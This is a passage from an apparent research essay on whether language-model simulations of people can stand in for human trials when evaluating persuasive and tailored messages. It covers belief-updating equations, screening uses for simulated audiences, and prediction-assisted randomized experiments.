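A simulation can also seem to pass a test because it reproduces a familiar theory. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) varied how much background a simulated persuader and listener shared. Nearly every model was more persuasive when the two shared half of their attributes than when they shared none. The researchers treated this as a check on their method, because psychologists have long held that people listen more to those who resemble them. But that theory probably appears many times in a language model's training data, so the model could reproduce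 it without being able to predict how people behave.

A better check would use a human experiment that could not have been in the model's training data and that compared generic, tailored and mismatched messages. If the simulation reproduced the size and direction of the tailoring effect, an evaluator would have some reason to trust it on similar messages. It would also help to build each simulated person from a real participant's answers without mentioning the segment, so that the messages and the simulated audience weren't based on the same description.

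### Simulating how people change their minds

Cheng and colleagues try to make simulated listeners more varied by specifying how they respond to evidence. They give a model an equation for updating beliefs, in addition to or instead of a persona. One of their equations, from the economist David Grether, is

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

The strength of evidence is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When α and β are both 1, updating follows Bayes' rule. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 25% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 3, and then sees evidence with a strength of 4. Under Bayes' rule, their estimate rises to 57%. Someone with a β of 0.5, who underreacts to evidence, reaches only 40%. Someone with an α of 2, who gives too much weight to their old opinion, reaches 31%.

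The researchers tested this on criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913, with the model playing the court. Large models could follow the equations from a prompt, while small ones needed training, which reduced their errors by 26.5% for parameter values outside the training range. Those errors were measured against the equations' answers, not human ones. A separate test compared simulated verdicts with real ones, and for the stronger models the equations improved the match by roughly 5% to 9% over persona prompts. This comparison favored the equations because the researchers had fitted the equations' parameters to each judge's actual verdicts.

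This approach could make segment simulations less dependent on stereotypes. An evaluator could measure how strongly real Believers and Achievers react to evidence, then give those numbers to the models. But nobody seems to have measured such numbers for VALS types. The equations also describe only how someone weighs evidence of a given strength. A message tailored to Believers depends mostly on choosing arguments they would find strong, which the equations don't determine.

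### Where simulated people are already useful

A simulated audience can help an evaluator prepare a human trial by revealing that a message is confusing, that a chatbot abandons its assigned position or that a supposedly tailored message barely differs from the generic one. It can also screen out messages that seem to have no effect, although the evaluator should include a few randomly chosen rejects in the human trial to check the screening. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* provides reasonable support for this coarse selection, but the Reddit studies are a reason not to use simulated people to choose the most persuasive message.

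Simulation can also show what a model will try. Researchers can let a chatbot threaten a simulated pensioner and count the threats without hurting anyone. But they cannot infer from the simulated pensioner's reaction how many real pensioners would hand over money. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which simulates group discussions, likewise presents its results as hypotheses to test on people.

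Researchers can also keep the human participants and add model predictions about them. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) describes a method in which a model predicts how each real participant would answer in both the treatment and the control group. The researchers then correct the predicted effect using the participants' actual answers. For example, if the model predicts an effect of 5 points, but the treatment group scores 4 points lower than predicted and the control group scores as predicted, the corrected effect is 1 point. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) proposes a related method. Because real answers correct the predictions, a model's stereotypes make the result less precise but don't bias it.

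The reduction in sample size depends on how much the predictions add to what the evaluator already knows. If they explained 10% of the variation left after adjusting for people's earlier opinions, detecting a 1-point tailoring gain would take about 6,400 people instead of 7,100. The predictions cost little, so this reduction is worthwhile, but the evaluator would still need thousands of people to detect an overall gain and tens of thousands to test eight segments separately.
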